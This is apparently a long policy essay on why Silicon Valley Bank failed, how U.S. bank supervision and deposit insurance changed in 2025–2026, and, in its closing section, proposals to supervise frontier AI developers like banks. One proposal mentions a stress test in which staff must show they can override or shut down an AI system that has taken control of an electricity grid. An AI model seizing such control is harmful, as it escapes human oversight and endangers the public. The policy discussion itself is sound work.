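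SVB could have survived this loss if its depositors had stayed. The bonds would eventually be repaid in full, and a bank whose depositors accept little or no interest can wait for that. But about 94 per cent of SVB's deposits were uninsured. In theory, having so many uninsured deposits should have kept the bank careful, but its customers had apparently not been watching it very closely. Many kept their money in accounts that paid no interest, which Rosengren and Comati say businesses often accept in return for better terms on loans.

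SVB's managers made the position worse by removing the bank's hedges, contracts that would protect it if rates rose. They did this in 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising its main rate from 0.25 to 4.5 per cent, because they expected rates to fall again and wanted to take the profit. They watched a measure of the next year's income, which looked healthy, and paid less attention to a measure of the bank's long-run value, which had breached the bank's own limits for years. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review (SVBFG was the bank's parent company), reports that they responded to these breaches in April 2022 by assuming that deposits would stay longer. This lowered the model's estimate of risk, although the bank had not sold any bonds.

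### Growth and supervision side by side

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB together with California's state regulator. The Federal Reserve has one supervision programme for regional banks, with assets of $10 billion to $100 billion, and another for larger banks, with bigger teams and stricter standards. SVB moved to the large-bank programme in 2021. The Federal Reserve's review dates the move to February, but the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General dates it to June, after the bank's four-quarter average assets had passed $100 billion.

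| Period | The bank | Its supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Assets grow from about $50 billion to almost $70 billion | Rate liquidity 1 and everything else 2 |
| 2020 | Assets reach $113 billion | Class SVB as low-risk in the pandemic and cancel five examinations |
| May 2021 | Deposits are growing towards $191 billion | Regional team gives the same ratings again |
| November 2021 | Share price peaks | Large-bank team issues six findings on liquidity but puts off a downgrade |
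| March–May 2022 | Rates begin to rise and managers start removing hedges | Issue three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Internal stress test shows SVB $18 billion short of cash over 30 days | Lower the overall and management ratings to 3, and liquidity to 2 |
| December 2022 | Clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year | Warn superiors in a memo that SVB could lose heavily if it had to sell its bonds |
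| 10 March 2023 | Fails | Have 31 findings open and an enforcement agreement in draft |

While SVB was a regional bank, about three examiners worked on it regularly, and others joined them for particular examinations. The team's hours on the bank fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, although the bank was growing quickly. This was still more than the planning model recommended, and one San Francisco Fed employee called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". Several officials said the Federal Reserve had developed the model for community banks, which have less than $10 billion in assets. For 2019, the model recommended 3,920 hours on credit risk (the risk that borrowers would not repay) and 50 on liquidity.

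The large-bank programme devoted far more hours to SVB, 24,719 in 2022. But the San Francisco Fed asked for the extra staff only in March 2021, after SVB had passed $100 billion in assets, and did not fill the team until August 2022. It started late partly because senior officials did not want examiners to apply the stricter standards before the bank was legally subject to them.

### The run

By early 2023 SVB's customers had been drawing down their deposits for months. On Wednesday 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling nearly all the bonds it had not promised to hold to maturity, and that it planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. The same day, Silvergate, a bank that served cryptocurrency firms, announced that it was closing. SVB's customers began to speculate on social media about whether their own bank was solvent.

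On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's deposits and nearly three times its capital. They had asked to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, which brought the two-day total to about 86 per cent of deposits. The state regulator closed the bank on Friday morning.

SVB still owned tens of billions of dollars in government-backed bonds, which the Federal Reserve accepts as security for loans from its discount window, but it had pledged few of them there in advance. Others were with its custodian or with a Federal Home Loan Bank, a government-sponsored lender, and SVB could not move them quickly enough. It had never made a test transaction at the window or signed up for another Federal Reserve facility that lends against such bonds. Examiners had criticised its emergency funding plan in November 2021, but sixteen months later the bank had only partly fixed it.

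Better preparation might only have delayed the failure. At the discount window, a bank can borrow no more than the market value of the bonds it pledges, so the bank in the example could borrow at most $35.90 against bonds that had cost it $45. If depositors withdrew 86 per cent of their money, the bank would need about $79 and would have to pledge or sell nearly everything else it owned.

### What the examiners missed

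In the letter that accompanied the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors. Among other mistakes, the supervisors failed to recognise a danger that others at the Federal Reserve had already pointed out. In June 2022 a surveillance team in Washington named SVB as one of the banks with the largest unrecorded losses on bonds, and warned that such banks might have to take those losses if depositors left. Two months later, SVB's examiners wrote that its large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds reduced the risks of its rapid growth. They still thought of the bonds as a source of ready cash and assumed, as the bank's managers did, that its depositors were loyal.

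SVB had 31 open findings from its examiners, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall* (2023). But at least a dozen of them concerned computer systems and information security, and six concerned liquidity. Only one dealt with interest rates, and it criticised the bank's interest-rate model, not its bonds. The examiners issued that finding in November 2022, after most of the damage had been done.

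Jeremy Newell, speaking for a trade association of the largest banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examination had come to resemble management consulting and had neglected the core financial risks. His association had an interest in this view, since it implied that banks did not need more rules, but the list of findings partly supports him. He is less convincing if he means that examining the quality of management was a distraction. SVB's managers removed the hedges and changed the model, and in May 2022 supervisors correctly warned that the board was not overseeing risk properly.

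Examiners could see the main danger without privileged access. SVB published its bond losses, and its dependence on uninsured deposits was publicly known. Rosengren and Comati compared SVB with other banks with assets of $10 billion to $250 billion. For a decade, SVB was close to the 99th percentile in its reliance on uninsured deposits and around the 95th in the share of its assets held in securities.

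Access gave SVB's examiners information that outsiders lacked. They knew that the bank's internal stress tests showed a shortage of cash. They also knew that in October 2022 its managers had changed two assumptions in the tests, which reduced the reported 30-day shortage by about $13 billion without raising any money. The examiners planned to use their 2023 liquidity review to check whether the changes were reasonable, but the bank failed before they finished it. The exchange of information worked much as it should, but the supervisors did too little with what they received.

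### Why they waited

Examiners came close to stronger action several times. In February 2021, the regional team told SVB it was pursuing an enforcement action over weaknesses in information technology. Because the bank had more than $50 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve Board's lawyers would have had to review the action. The examiners dropped it, and staff later said they had not expected policymakers to pursue it.

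The new team considered downgrading SVB in the autumn of 2021. Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided to wait six months and gather more evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory so recently. Supervisors downgraded the bank in August 2022 and then planned a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would commit its directors to fixing its problems. Officials in San Francisco, two divisions of the Board and the state regulator all had to work on the draft, and they were still working on it when the bank failed almost seven months after the downgrade.

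The Federal Reserve's reviewers attributed some of this hesitation to a change in attitude after 2018, when Randal Quarles oversaw supervision. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them, although no written policy required it. This is plausible, but these employees also had reason to excuse their own inaction, and Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter supervision than Quarles did. Quarles also stopped heading supervision in October 2021, before the longest delays. Tarullo notes that the shortcomings at the three banks that failed in 2023 lasted under both Republican and Democratic leadership.

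Supervisors had also been slow long before Quarles. According to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the review mentions an earlier finding that examiners had seen the risks at banks that failed between 2009 and 2011 but acted too late. The New Republic's *The Truth About Banking Regulation?* cites congressional auditors' evidence from the 1980s. In a sample of 72 institutions that the FDIC knew to be in trouble, about half received only a warning, and most of those did not correct the problem.

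Rosengren, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, and Comati argue that American supervisors act forcefully once a bank has lost money, but seldom when it takes the risk. This would also explain the older cases. SVB had been using uninsured deposits to buy long-dated bonds since at least 2009, when it had about $13 billion in assets, and its shares far outperformed an index of bank shares for most of that time. An examiner who had made it buy shorter bonds in 2015 would have reduced its profits for years, and could not have pointed to a loss to justify the decision until 2022.

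Her superiors might not have rewarded her either. Board staff in Washington graded San Francisco's supervision every year, and from 2019 to 2022 every grade was "Strong" or "Effective", the top two of four. They rated the large-bank programme "Strong" for 2022, when SVB's bond losses grew to nearly the size of its capital. The same staff had helped to decide the bank's ratings, so they were partly grading their own work.

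SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, was also a director of the San Francisco Fed. Officials kept him on the board after the bank's troubles became clear because removing him might have revealed confidential information about the bank, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed's supervision of SVB* (2023). Reserve Bank directors take no part in supervision, so his position is not evidence of regulatory capture, but it shows how secrecy about a bank's condition can make even an ordinary precaution difficult.

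### Rules or supervisors?

After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter standards on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests and tougher liquidity requirements. Greg Becker, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, asked the Senate to raise this threshold in 2015, according to Global Relay's *Regulators face questions over missed warning signs at Silicon Valley Bank*. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve relaxed its rules for many of these banks in 2019.

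SVB had about $50 billion in assets when the law passed. The change delayed closer supervision by at least three years, during which the bank more than doubled in size. Even after SVB crossed $100 billion, transition periods postponed some of the new requirements, and the bank failed before all of them applied.

Greg Feldberg, Carey Mott and Jill Cetina blame regulation in the title of their 2025 paper, *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*, which Tarullo cites as part of the continuing dispute over capital and liquidity rules. Rosengren and Comati think supervisors were at fault for most of the bank's history, but they also find it hard to imagine that SVB could have kept the same balance sheet under the older standards. The Federal Reserve's reviewers wrote more cautiously that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made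 it more resilient (quoted in Reg Report, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, rejects the emphasis on the 2018 law and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate rises, though most American banks survived the same rises.

How much the older rules would have helped depends on their details. A stress test that assumed sharply higher interest rates would have exposed SVB's weakness, but the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios in those years assumed a recession with very low short-term rates. SVB would probably have done fairly well in those. Tougher liquidity rules would have been more useful, because they require a bank to plan for losing uninsured deposits. But Treasury bonds and many agency bonds count towards those requirements at market value, so SVB could have met part of the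 requirements with bonds it already had.

Tarullo observes that SVB, like the other two banks, mostly complied with the rules before its rapid decline. Those who blame regulation can take this as proof that the rules were too weak, while those who blame supervision can reply that supervisors exist largely to find dangers that the rules allow. SVB apparently did break one rule, however. From July 2022 it had to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress, and its own tests showed that it did not. Its managers called the deficit an "operational shortfall", and the examiners accepted this. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought the examiners should have ordered the bank to raise more cash immediately.

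A stricter rule would therefore have needed someone willing to enforce it, but it would still have made the examiners' job easier. Their November 2021 findings relied partly on guidance for banks of all sizes, and the Federal Reserve had declared earlier that year that such guidance did not have the force of law. An examiner has less to prove when a bank has broken a rule than when its plans seem unrealistic. The weaker rules help explain why a small team was still using a planning model for community banks on a bank with $100 billion in assets. They are a poor explanation for what happened after November 2021, when a larger team had found serious weaknesses and had the power to act on them.

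The supervisors also had an opportunity to act that did not depend on the 2018 law. In February 2021 SVB applied to buy Boston Private, a bank with wealthy customers and large uninsured deposits of its own. Rosengren and Comati think the Federal Reserve should have made its approval conditional on a thorough liquidity stress test. The Board approved the purchase that June.

### Could anyone have acted in time?

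By the Thursday afternoon of the run, no examiner could have saved SVB. The run took two days, and supervisors who take nine months to settle a rating cannot respond that quickly. The Federal Reserve's reviewers considered the run far faster than any precedent at a large bank. SVB's own stress tests had assumed that much of the money withdrawn in a crisis would leave between the second and third months.

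The run was so fast that examiners got no second chance, but SVB had been vulnerable for more than a decade. In 2019 examiners could have asked it to buy shorter-term bonds and attract more insured deposits, which would have cost it some profit. By September 2022 its unrecorded losses were about 110 per cent of its capital. It could then reduce its exposure only by selling bonds and admitting the losses, or by asking investors for capital and explaining why it needed the money. When it finally tried both in March 2023, it started the run.

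Tougher action in the last few months before the collapse might not have been enough. If examiners had forced SVB to raise capital in November 2022, they might have saved it, or they might have brought the run forward. Their memorandum of understanding dealt mainly with governance and liquidity planning, and the bank would have needed time to carry it out. Earlier action would have been safer and cheaper, but the examiners would have had less evidence that it was necessary.

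A Brookings commentary proposed publishing CAMELS ratings so that the public could judge both banks and their supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would have seen a satisfactory overall rating until August 2022, along with the best possible score for liquidity, and might have felt safer than they should have. The downgrade could then have started a run when the bank had already lost most of its capital at market prices. Publication would have been more useful for judging the supervisors, since outsiders could have asked much sooner why a bank that depended so heavily on uninsured deposits had the top liquidity score.

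### The rescue and the other two banks

*Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (Zahn, 2023) reports that Signature Bank, in New York, failed on Sunday 12 March, two days after SVB. Signature also relied heavily on uninsured deposits, and customers had withdrawn about a fifth of its deposits within hours on the Friday. That Sunday the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect every depositor at both banks, whatever the size of the account. The law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank by the method that costs its fund least, but makes an exception when the authorities agree that this would endanger the financial system. They used the exception because they feared runs on other regional banks when business resumed on Monday.

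The Federal Reserve also created a facility that lent against government-backed bonds at face value. The bank in the example could have borrowed $45 against bonds worth $35.90. This helped banks with the same problem as SVB avoid selling their bonds, but it also meant the Federal Reserve was lending more than its collateral was worth.

The FDIC first estimated that SVB's failure would cost the insurance fund $20 billion, and lowered the figure to $16.1 billion in May 2023. If depositors had shared a loss of that size, they would have lost about 13 cents of every dollar still in the bank after Thursday's withdrawals, while customers who withdrew their money on Thursday would have lost nothing. SVB's shareholders received no protection.

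Other banks paid for the rescue of the uninsured depositors. The law required the FDIC to recover that cost from the industry, so it began collecting a special charge in 2024. Because the FDIC exempted the first $5 billion of each bank's uninsured deposits, large banks paid nearly all of the charge and most small banks paid nothing. Taxpayers did not pay directly, although banks may have passed some of the cost on to their customers.

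First Republic, in San Francisco, failed on 1 May. It had given wealthy customers large mortgages at low fixed rates, which lost value for the same reason as SVB's bonds, and many of its deposits were uninsured. JPMorgan Chase took over all its deposits, so the authorities did not need another special exception, but the FDIC expected the sale to cost its fund about $13 billion. By assets, First Republic, SVB and Signature were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history.

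The FDIC supervised Signature and First Republic, so the habits of one Reserve Bank cannot explain all the failures of 2023. The industry's balance sheets also changed little afterwards. Rosengren and Comati found that many of the banks that relied most on uninsured deposits at the end of 2022 still did in 2025, although none combined this with long-dated bonds to the extent SVB had. The rescue may be part of the reason, since it gave large depositors some grounds to expect protection next time.

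## Has the exchange between insurance and examination lasted?

The institutions behind the exchange have lasted very well. The FDIC has insured deposits without a break since 1934, the Federal Reserve still lends through its discount window, and examiners still inspect every insured bank. But a government could keep all its promises to depositors while asking steadily less of banks, and the institutions would look the same from outside. The record is less reassuring on whether what the government provides and what it asks of banks have stayed in proportion.

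### Why the institutions survived

A bank's customers could move their money on any day, so the bank always needs its insurance and has to keep accepting examination. Depositors have also come to expect cover, and a politician who wanted to end it would have to tell them that their savings were no longer safe. Bankers came to support deposit insurance too. The American Bankers Association fought it in 1933, but by October 2025 the Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, was supporting a bill to extend it (ICBA, 2025).

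Congress has often expanded deposit insurance and bank supervision together, usually after banks had failed. The 1966 Act that let the agencies issue cease-and-desist orders also raised the insurance limit from $10,000 to $15,000. After the 2007–2009 crisis, Congress made the $250,000 limit permanent in the same law that imposed stricter supervision on large banks. In 1980, however, it raised the limit to $100,000 while the savings and loan supervisor was relaxing its standards. Today's limit is a hundred times the original $2,500, or roughly four times after adjusting for inflation.

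### How the balance can tilt

In the earlier example, the guarantee for an insured bank with $100 of assets and $5 of capital was worth $0.39 when examiners held asset volatility to 5 per cent, and $1.89 when nobody restrained it. If examiners become less effective and hold volatility only to 7.5 per cent, Merton's formula values the guarantee at about $1.07.

| | Stronger supervision | Weaker supervision |
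|---|---|---|
| Volatility of assets | 5 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| Value of the guarantee | $0.39 | $1.07 |
| Bank's fee | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Insurer's expected loss | $0.31 | $0.99 |
| Bank's net gain from joining | $0.21 | $0.89 |

The insurer's expected loss has more than tripled, although Congress has not changed the fee or the cover. The 7.5 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows how much the recent changes will affect real banks. The insurer could charge higher premiums to make up the difference, but premiums depend partly on examiners' ratings. If examiners become more generous, premiums will tend to fall when they should rise.

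Oversight is also easier to cut than insurance. Congress sets the limit on cover by statute, and depositors would notice a reduction immediately. The Federal Reserve recently changed its approach to supervision with a memo to staff, and if an examiner doesn't raise a concern, hardly anyone outside the bank will know. However, regulators can restore oversight in the same way. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), the number of open findings at small and regional banks fell in 2025 to roughly its level before the 2023 failures, so it had evidently risen in between. Michael Barr, the governor who led the review of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), argued in a speech published by Mondo Visione that calm periods have repeatedly led to efforts to weaken supervision.

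### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The latest changes differ a good deal in legal force.

| Change | Who is making it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the Federal Reserve Board's supervision staff by 30 per cent | Federal Reserve | Plan, with a target of the end of 2026 |
| Narrow the grounds for findings and enforcement | Federal Reserve | Guidance, issued in October 2025 and revised in April 2026 |
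| Define "unsafe or unsound practice" and limit findings | OCC and FDIC | Final rule, effective 2 November 2026 |
| Make it easier for a large bank to count as "well managed" | Federal Reserve | Final, effective 16 January 2026 |
| Focus CAMELS ratings on financial risk | All three agencies, with other supervisors | Proposed in May 2026 |
| Examine healthy banks under $6 billion every 18 months | Congress and all three agencies | In force since 14 September 2026 |
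| Raise the size thresholds for closer supervision | Federal Reserve | Announced in October 2026, with proposals to follow |
| Insure up to $5 million more in business accounts | Congress | Bill introduced in March 2026 |

At the end of October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that she planned to shrink the division from 500 people to about 350, according to Banking Dive. She hoped to do this mostly through retirements and voluntary departures. Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve as a whole aimed to cut its staff by about 10 per cent. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the cut came while regulators were also reducing capital requirements and undermining stress tests.

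The plan applies to the Board's staff, while most examiners who visit banks work for the regional Reserve Banks. A smaller headquarters might speed up some decisions, since officials in Washington helped delay SVB's downgrade. But the team that warned about SVB's bond losses in 2022 was also in Washington. Former regulators warn in Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* that the division may become less efficient.

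The change for small banks is more modest. Congress made it in a housing law. According to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026), a bank with a formal enforcement proceeding or order outstanding does not qualify for the 18-month cycle. Examiners can still examine a bank sooner if they are worried.

### From possible harm to likely harm

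Most of the agencies' enforcement powers depend on the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice", which Congress never defined. Courts have often relied on a description that John Horne, who chaired the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress in 1966. He described such a practice as conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, whose "possible consequences" would be abnormal risk or loss.

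The new rule, set out in OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), still requires the conduct to be imprudent. The conduct must also either have already done the bank material financial harm, or be likely to do such harm or to create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Some commenters on the proposal feared that this would prevent the agencies from dealing with rare disasters. Suppose one bank's practice has a 10 per cent chance of destroying its $1 billion of capital, while another's has a 60 per cent chance of costing it $100 million. The first practice has the higher expected cost, $100 million against $60 million, but only the second is likely to cause a loss.

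The agencies' reference to the insurance fund partly answers this objection. They give the example of a bank whose poor arrangements for emergency funding might do no harm in ordinary times but could make it fail under stress. They also declined to put a number on "likely", such as a chance of more than half, so how much the rule restrains examiners will depend on how they and the courts read the word.

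The final definition does not cover bankers themselves, although the agencies first proposed to include them. A single reckless lending officer can seldom materially harm a very large bank, so under the proposal he might have escaped punishment there and repeated his mistakes at a small one.

The standard for a supervisory finding is lower, since examiners need only reasonably expect material harm under current or foreseeable conditions. The OCC and FDIC argue that this would have been enough to act against SVB, because examiners could have considered a steep rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. They are probably right about 2022, but SVB had bought most of its bonds by then. In March 2021, when SVB could have changed course cheaply, most Federal Reserve policymakers projected rates near zero until the end of 2023. The rule allows examiners to consider a range of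 outcomes, but an examiner who wanted to warn SVB that spring would have needed "objective facts and sound reasoning" to disagree with those policymakers.

The agencies require a bank to act on a finding, but they state that failing to do so is not by itself an unsafe practice. If the bank has broken no law, examiners may have to wait until harm is likely before they can get an order. SVB took sixteen months to fix only part of its emergency funding plan, so supervision most needed strengthening in the period between a finding and an order.

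### The Federal Reserve's version

The Federal Reserve did not join that rule. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), by its director of supervision and his deputy, sets comparable limits through guidance, which a later vice chair could replace more easily than a rule. Examiners may issue a finding over a bank's safety only if a weakness creates "a significant probability of significant harm" to its finances or has already caused such harm. Enforcement over an unsafe practice requires both the probability and the harm to be "abnormal", which means substantially higher than significant.

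Once a bank's internal auditors have confirmed that it has corrected a weakness, examiners should normally rely on that work and close the finding without waiting to see whether the correction lasts. If it doesn't, they can issue a new finding. Examiners also need a senior official's approval to review one issue across several large banks, although such comparisons are among the better protections against capture. Guynn and Williams encourage banks to report any failure to follow the new principles, which may make cautious examiners more cautious.

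Some of the guidance would have helped at SVB. Under it, a loss counts as significant harm if it would leave a bank less than well capitalised, whether its assets are valued at cost or at market prices. SVB's unrecorded bond losses would easily have met that test by late 2022. But the guidance also says examiners should no longer make banks pledge assets at the discount window in advance as a condition of borrowing there later, a precaution SVB had largely neglected.

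In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began checking every open safety and soundness finding against the new principles, and closing or downgrading those that did not fit. It had about 1,600 findings open at the end of 2025, not counting those at smaller foreign banks. It also changed how it rates large banks. A bank needs "well managed" status to enter some businesses. It used to lose that status if one of its three grades was poor, but now it can keep it if that grade is not too low. The Federal Reserve reports that the share of large banks considered well managed rose once the new definition took effect. Barr, who voted against the change, called it "tantamount to grade inflation".

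### Bowman's case and Barr's

Bowman argues that examiners' attention had drifted from financial risk to process. When she announced the first version of the guidance, she said she was sharpening the focus of supervision, not narrowing it (Mondo Visione, *Federal Reserve Board Releases Information Regarding Enhancements To Bank Supervision*, 2025). Her main evidence is SVB. She said in an October 2026 speech that the bank had received 54 findings from 2019 until it failed, and that none addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks (reported in The Ritz Herald, *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*).

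Bowman's "none" is hard to reconcile with the records the Federal Reserve released in 2023, which include six findings on liquidity and one on SVB's interest-rate model. Bowman may mean that no finding told SVB to hold fewer long-dated bonds or rely less on uninsured deposits, and that would be a fair criticism. The pattern extends beyond SVB. At the end of 2025, information technology and operational risk made up the largest group of open findings at small and regional banks, well ahead of market and liquidity risk. However, this category includes cyberattacks, which can cost a bank money.

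Barr replies that weak management usually appears first as inconsistent processes, unclear responsibility and warnings that never reach the people who could act on them, rather than as a shortage of capital or cash. Ratings that respond only to financial harm will therefore come too late, he argues. The stale land valuations at the imaginary FDIC-supervised bank are an example, because they were only a weakness in procedure until a developer defaulted. They would probably justify a finding even under the new standard, but at a bank that had only just begun such lending, an examiner might have been limited to a nonbinding observation.

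Several commenters on the OCC and FDIC's proposal made Barr's argument. The agencies replied that the commenters had not demonstrated a link between weak procedures and later losses, and that such a link did not match supervisors' experience. The agencies gave no data of their own. One could test for the link by comparing later losses at banks whose findings the Federal Reserve closed in 2026 with those at similar banks whose findings stayed open. But the records are confidential, and any difference might not appear until the next recession.

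Bowman seems right that examiners spent too much effort at SVB on secondary matters, but the new thresholds are a less convincing remedy. She says herself that supervisors knew about the bank's main risks at least nine months before it failed. They were slow to act, partly because they wanted more evidence and partly because too many officials had to agree. Requiring them to show that serious harm is probable could make them spend even longer gathering evidence.

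Her reorganisation addresses the delay more directly. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) describes her plan to replace the twelve supervisory districts with five regions, each with one leader responsible for all supervision there. In the same speech, she questioned whether banks should leave the community bank programme when they reach $10 billion in assets. SVB is a reason for caution about raising thresholds, although she would let a bank's activities as well as its size determine how closely examiners watch it.

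### More cover for business accounts

While the agencies were narrowing supervision, some members of Congress were trying to extend the insurance. A company that pays each of its 100 employees $5,000 a month needs $500,000 in its account on payday, twice the insured limit. Many of SVB's customers were in this position and joined the run partly because they feared missing payroll.

The U.S. Senate's *Main Street Depositor Protection Act* (2026) would increase FDIC insurance for payment accounts that pay no interest. The FDIC would choose a limit of up to $5 million, on top of the ordinary $250,000. A version introduced in October 2025 would have allowed $10 million. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026), the new version was one of four deposit insurance bills lawmakers announced on 25 March. The ICBA (2026) still listed it as pending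 in spring 2026.

The bill excludes the branches of foreign banks and the eight American banking groups that regulators class as globally systemically important, because their failure would pose the greatest risk to the financial system. Its supporters want to help smaller banks keep business customers who might otherwise move to a giant bank, expecting the government to rescue it. Banks with $10 billion or less in assets would pay nothing extra for the new cover for ten years. Larger banks, presumably including the eight excluded groups, would have to make up any shortfall in the insurance fund.

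More deposit insurance would probably prevent some runs. It would also remove a reason for business customers to watch their banks, though that reason had little effect at SVB. If depositors provide little discipline, little is lost by insuring them, but oversight then depends even more on examiners. The bill adds no new examination requirement.

The bill would also make the cover hard to withdraw. Once the FDIC had set the new limit, only Congress could change it, even if a future FDIC board thought it too generous. The government gave such accounts unlimited cover during the 2007–2009 crisis and let that cover expire at the end of 2012 without starting a run.

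### Choosing a milder supervisor

A bank can also change the terms of its exchange by changing its supervisor. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, converted its national bank into a federal savings bank. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) took over supervision of the bank from the OCC and of its parent company from the Federal Reserve. The OTS had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it oversaw, so it had reason to welcome a large firm.

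Five months later Countrywide was drawing on its emergency credit lines, and in January 2008 Bank of America agreed to buy it. Countrywide had made many of its bad loans under its earlier supervisors, so the switch came too late to explain most of its losses. But it had been able to choose a more lenient examiner without giving up any deposit insurance. In 2010 Congress voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision and generally barred banks from changing charters while under a formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding.

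The changes of 2026 may give banks a new reason to switch charters. Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) points out that state supervisors have not adopted the federal limits, so a state examiner may write a formal finding where a federal one would record only an observation. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors warned of inconsistent treatment and asked the OCC and FDIC to wait until the Federal Reserve had aligned its standards, but the two agencies went ahead. A New York bank that found the state's examiners too demanding could apply for a national charter and keep all its insurance. If the agencies issue fewer enforcement orders under the new standards, the 2010 restriction will also stop fewer banks from switching.

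### Central-bank accounts without the rest

Some firms want only part of what the government gives banks. A master account at a Reserve Bank lets a bank hold money at the central bank and pay other banks without going through a competitor. Custodia, a Wyoming-chartered bank for digital assets, applied for one in 2020. It had no federal deposit insurance and planned to back deposits fully with cash and other safe assets instead of lending them out.

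Custodia also applied to join the Federal Reserve System, which would have subjected it to federal examination, so it was not trying to avoid examiners. In January 2023 the Board rejected its membership application and the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City refused it an account. Custodia sued, arguing that the law entitled every eligible bank to an account, but a district court and then, in October 2025, a federal appeals court sided with the Reserve Bank. The decisions preserve some of the leverage that the early Reserve Banks had over borrowers, because a Reserve Bank that can refuse an account can also demand information before granting one.

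The Federal Reserve has since become more open to such firms. In December 2025 it withdrew a 2023 policy that had limited what its state member banks could do, and gave both insured and uninsured members a way to seek approval for novel activities. The same month, it asked for public comment on a "payment account". The holder could make payments through the Federal Reserve, but could not earn interest, borrow from the discount window, overdraw the account, or exceed a cap on its balance.

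These terms keep the exchange roughly proportionate, since a firm that cannot borrow from the Federal Reserve and has no insured depositors puts less public money at risk. That would justify lighter examination, provided the government actually let the firm's customers bear their losses. But SVB's uninsured depositors had no legal claim to protection either, and the government protected them within three days of the bank's failure.

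## Who has proposed bank-style supervision for AI developers?

Several writers have proposed that officials examine frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, much as they examine banks. The proposals differ on who should do the examining and what examiners could order. Unlike banks, developers have no insured depositors and cannot borrow at the discount window, and most of the proposals give little detail about what developers would get in return. In October 2026, one developer gave a small team of outsiders continuing access to its internal systems.

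### A licence to train

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that legislators forbid certain activities unless a developer submits to supervision. His main example is training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors would receive regular reports on the developer's work, safety measures and test results. They could also read internal documents, interview staff, sit in on meetings, and learn about new capabilities before the developer announced them. In his summary of the plan, Wills doesn't specify who would pay.

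At first, supervisors would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

Under Wills's proposal, developers would have to accept examination to operate, as most banks do today. In return, they would receive permission to do what they can already do without asking. This would cost the government no money, but companies would have little reason to support the law.

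In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind this summary, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only when no other form of regulation can achieve their aim, supervision can achieve it, and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. However, he also calls many of the most serious AI risks speculative, and treats this as a reason to prefer supervisors, who can watch and wait, to rigid rules. The uncertainty also makes it harder to weigh the aim against the risks of discretion, because officials would get their discretion immediately, while the harm it is meant to prevent might never occur.

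### Examiners inside the company

In May 2026, Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), both professors at the Wharton School, made a similar case in the *Wall Street Journal*. Conti-Brown is also Vanatta's co-author on the history of bank supervision. They prefer bank supervision both to product-safety laws and to an agency that approves products one at a time, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. They consider banks "too dynamic for one-time approval", and think the same of AI developers. A hostile blog post, *Experts Everywhere*, quotes parts of the article.

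Their AI supervisor could be funded by industry fees. The Senate would confirm the supervisor's leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day politics.

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, applies the banking model in more detail. In an article published in Arabic as *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* (roughly, "AI companies need close supervision"), he proposes a new government office with a resident team at every frontier developer. The team would monitor an AI model from early design and run a version of the stress tests that large banks face. For example, a company might have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system that had gained control of an electricity grid. The company would not see the scenario in advance.

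Hughes would also move senior examiners to a different company every three years. The Comptroller's office allows its senior examiners five years at one bank, which Hughes considers too long for an industry that changes as quickly as AI. But if an examiner needs a year to understand how a developer works, she would spend a third of each posting learning.

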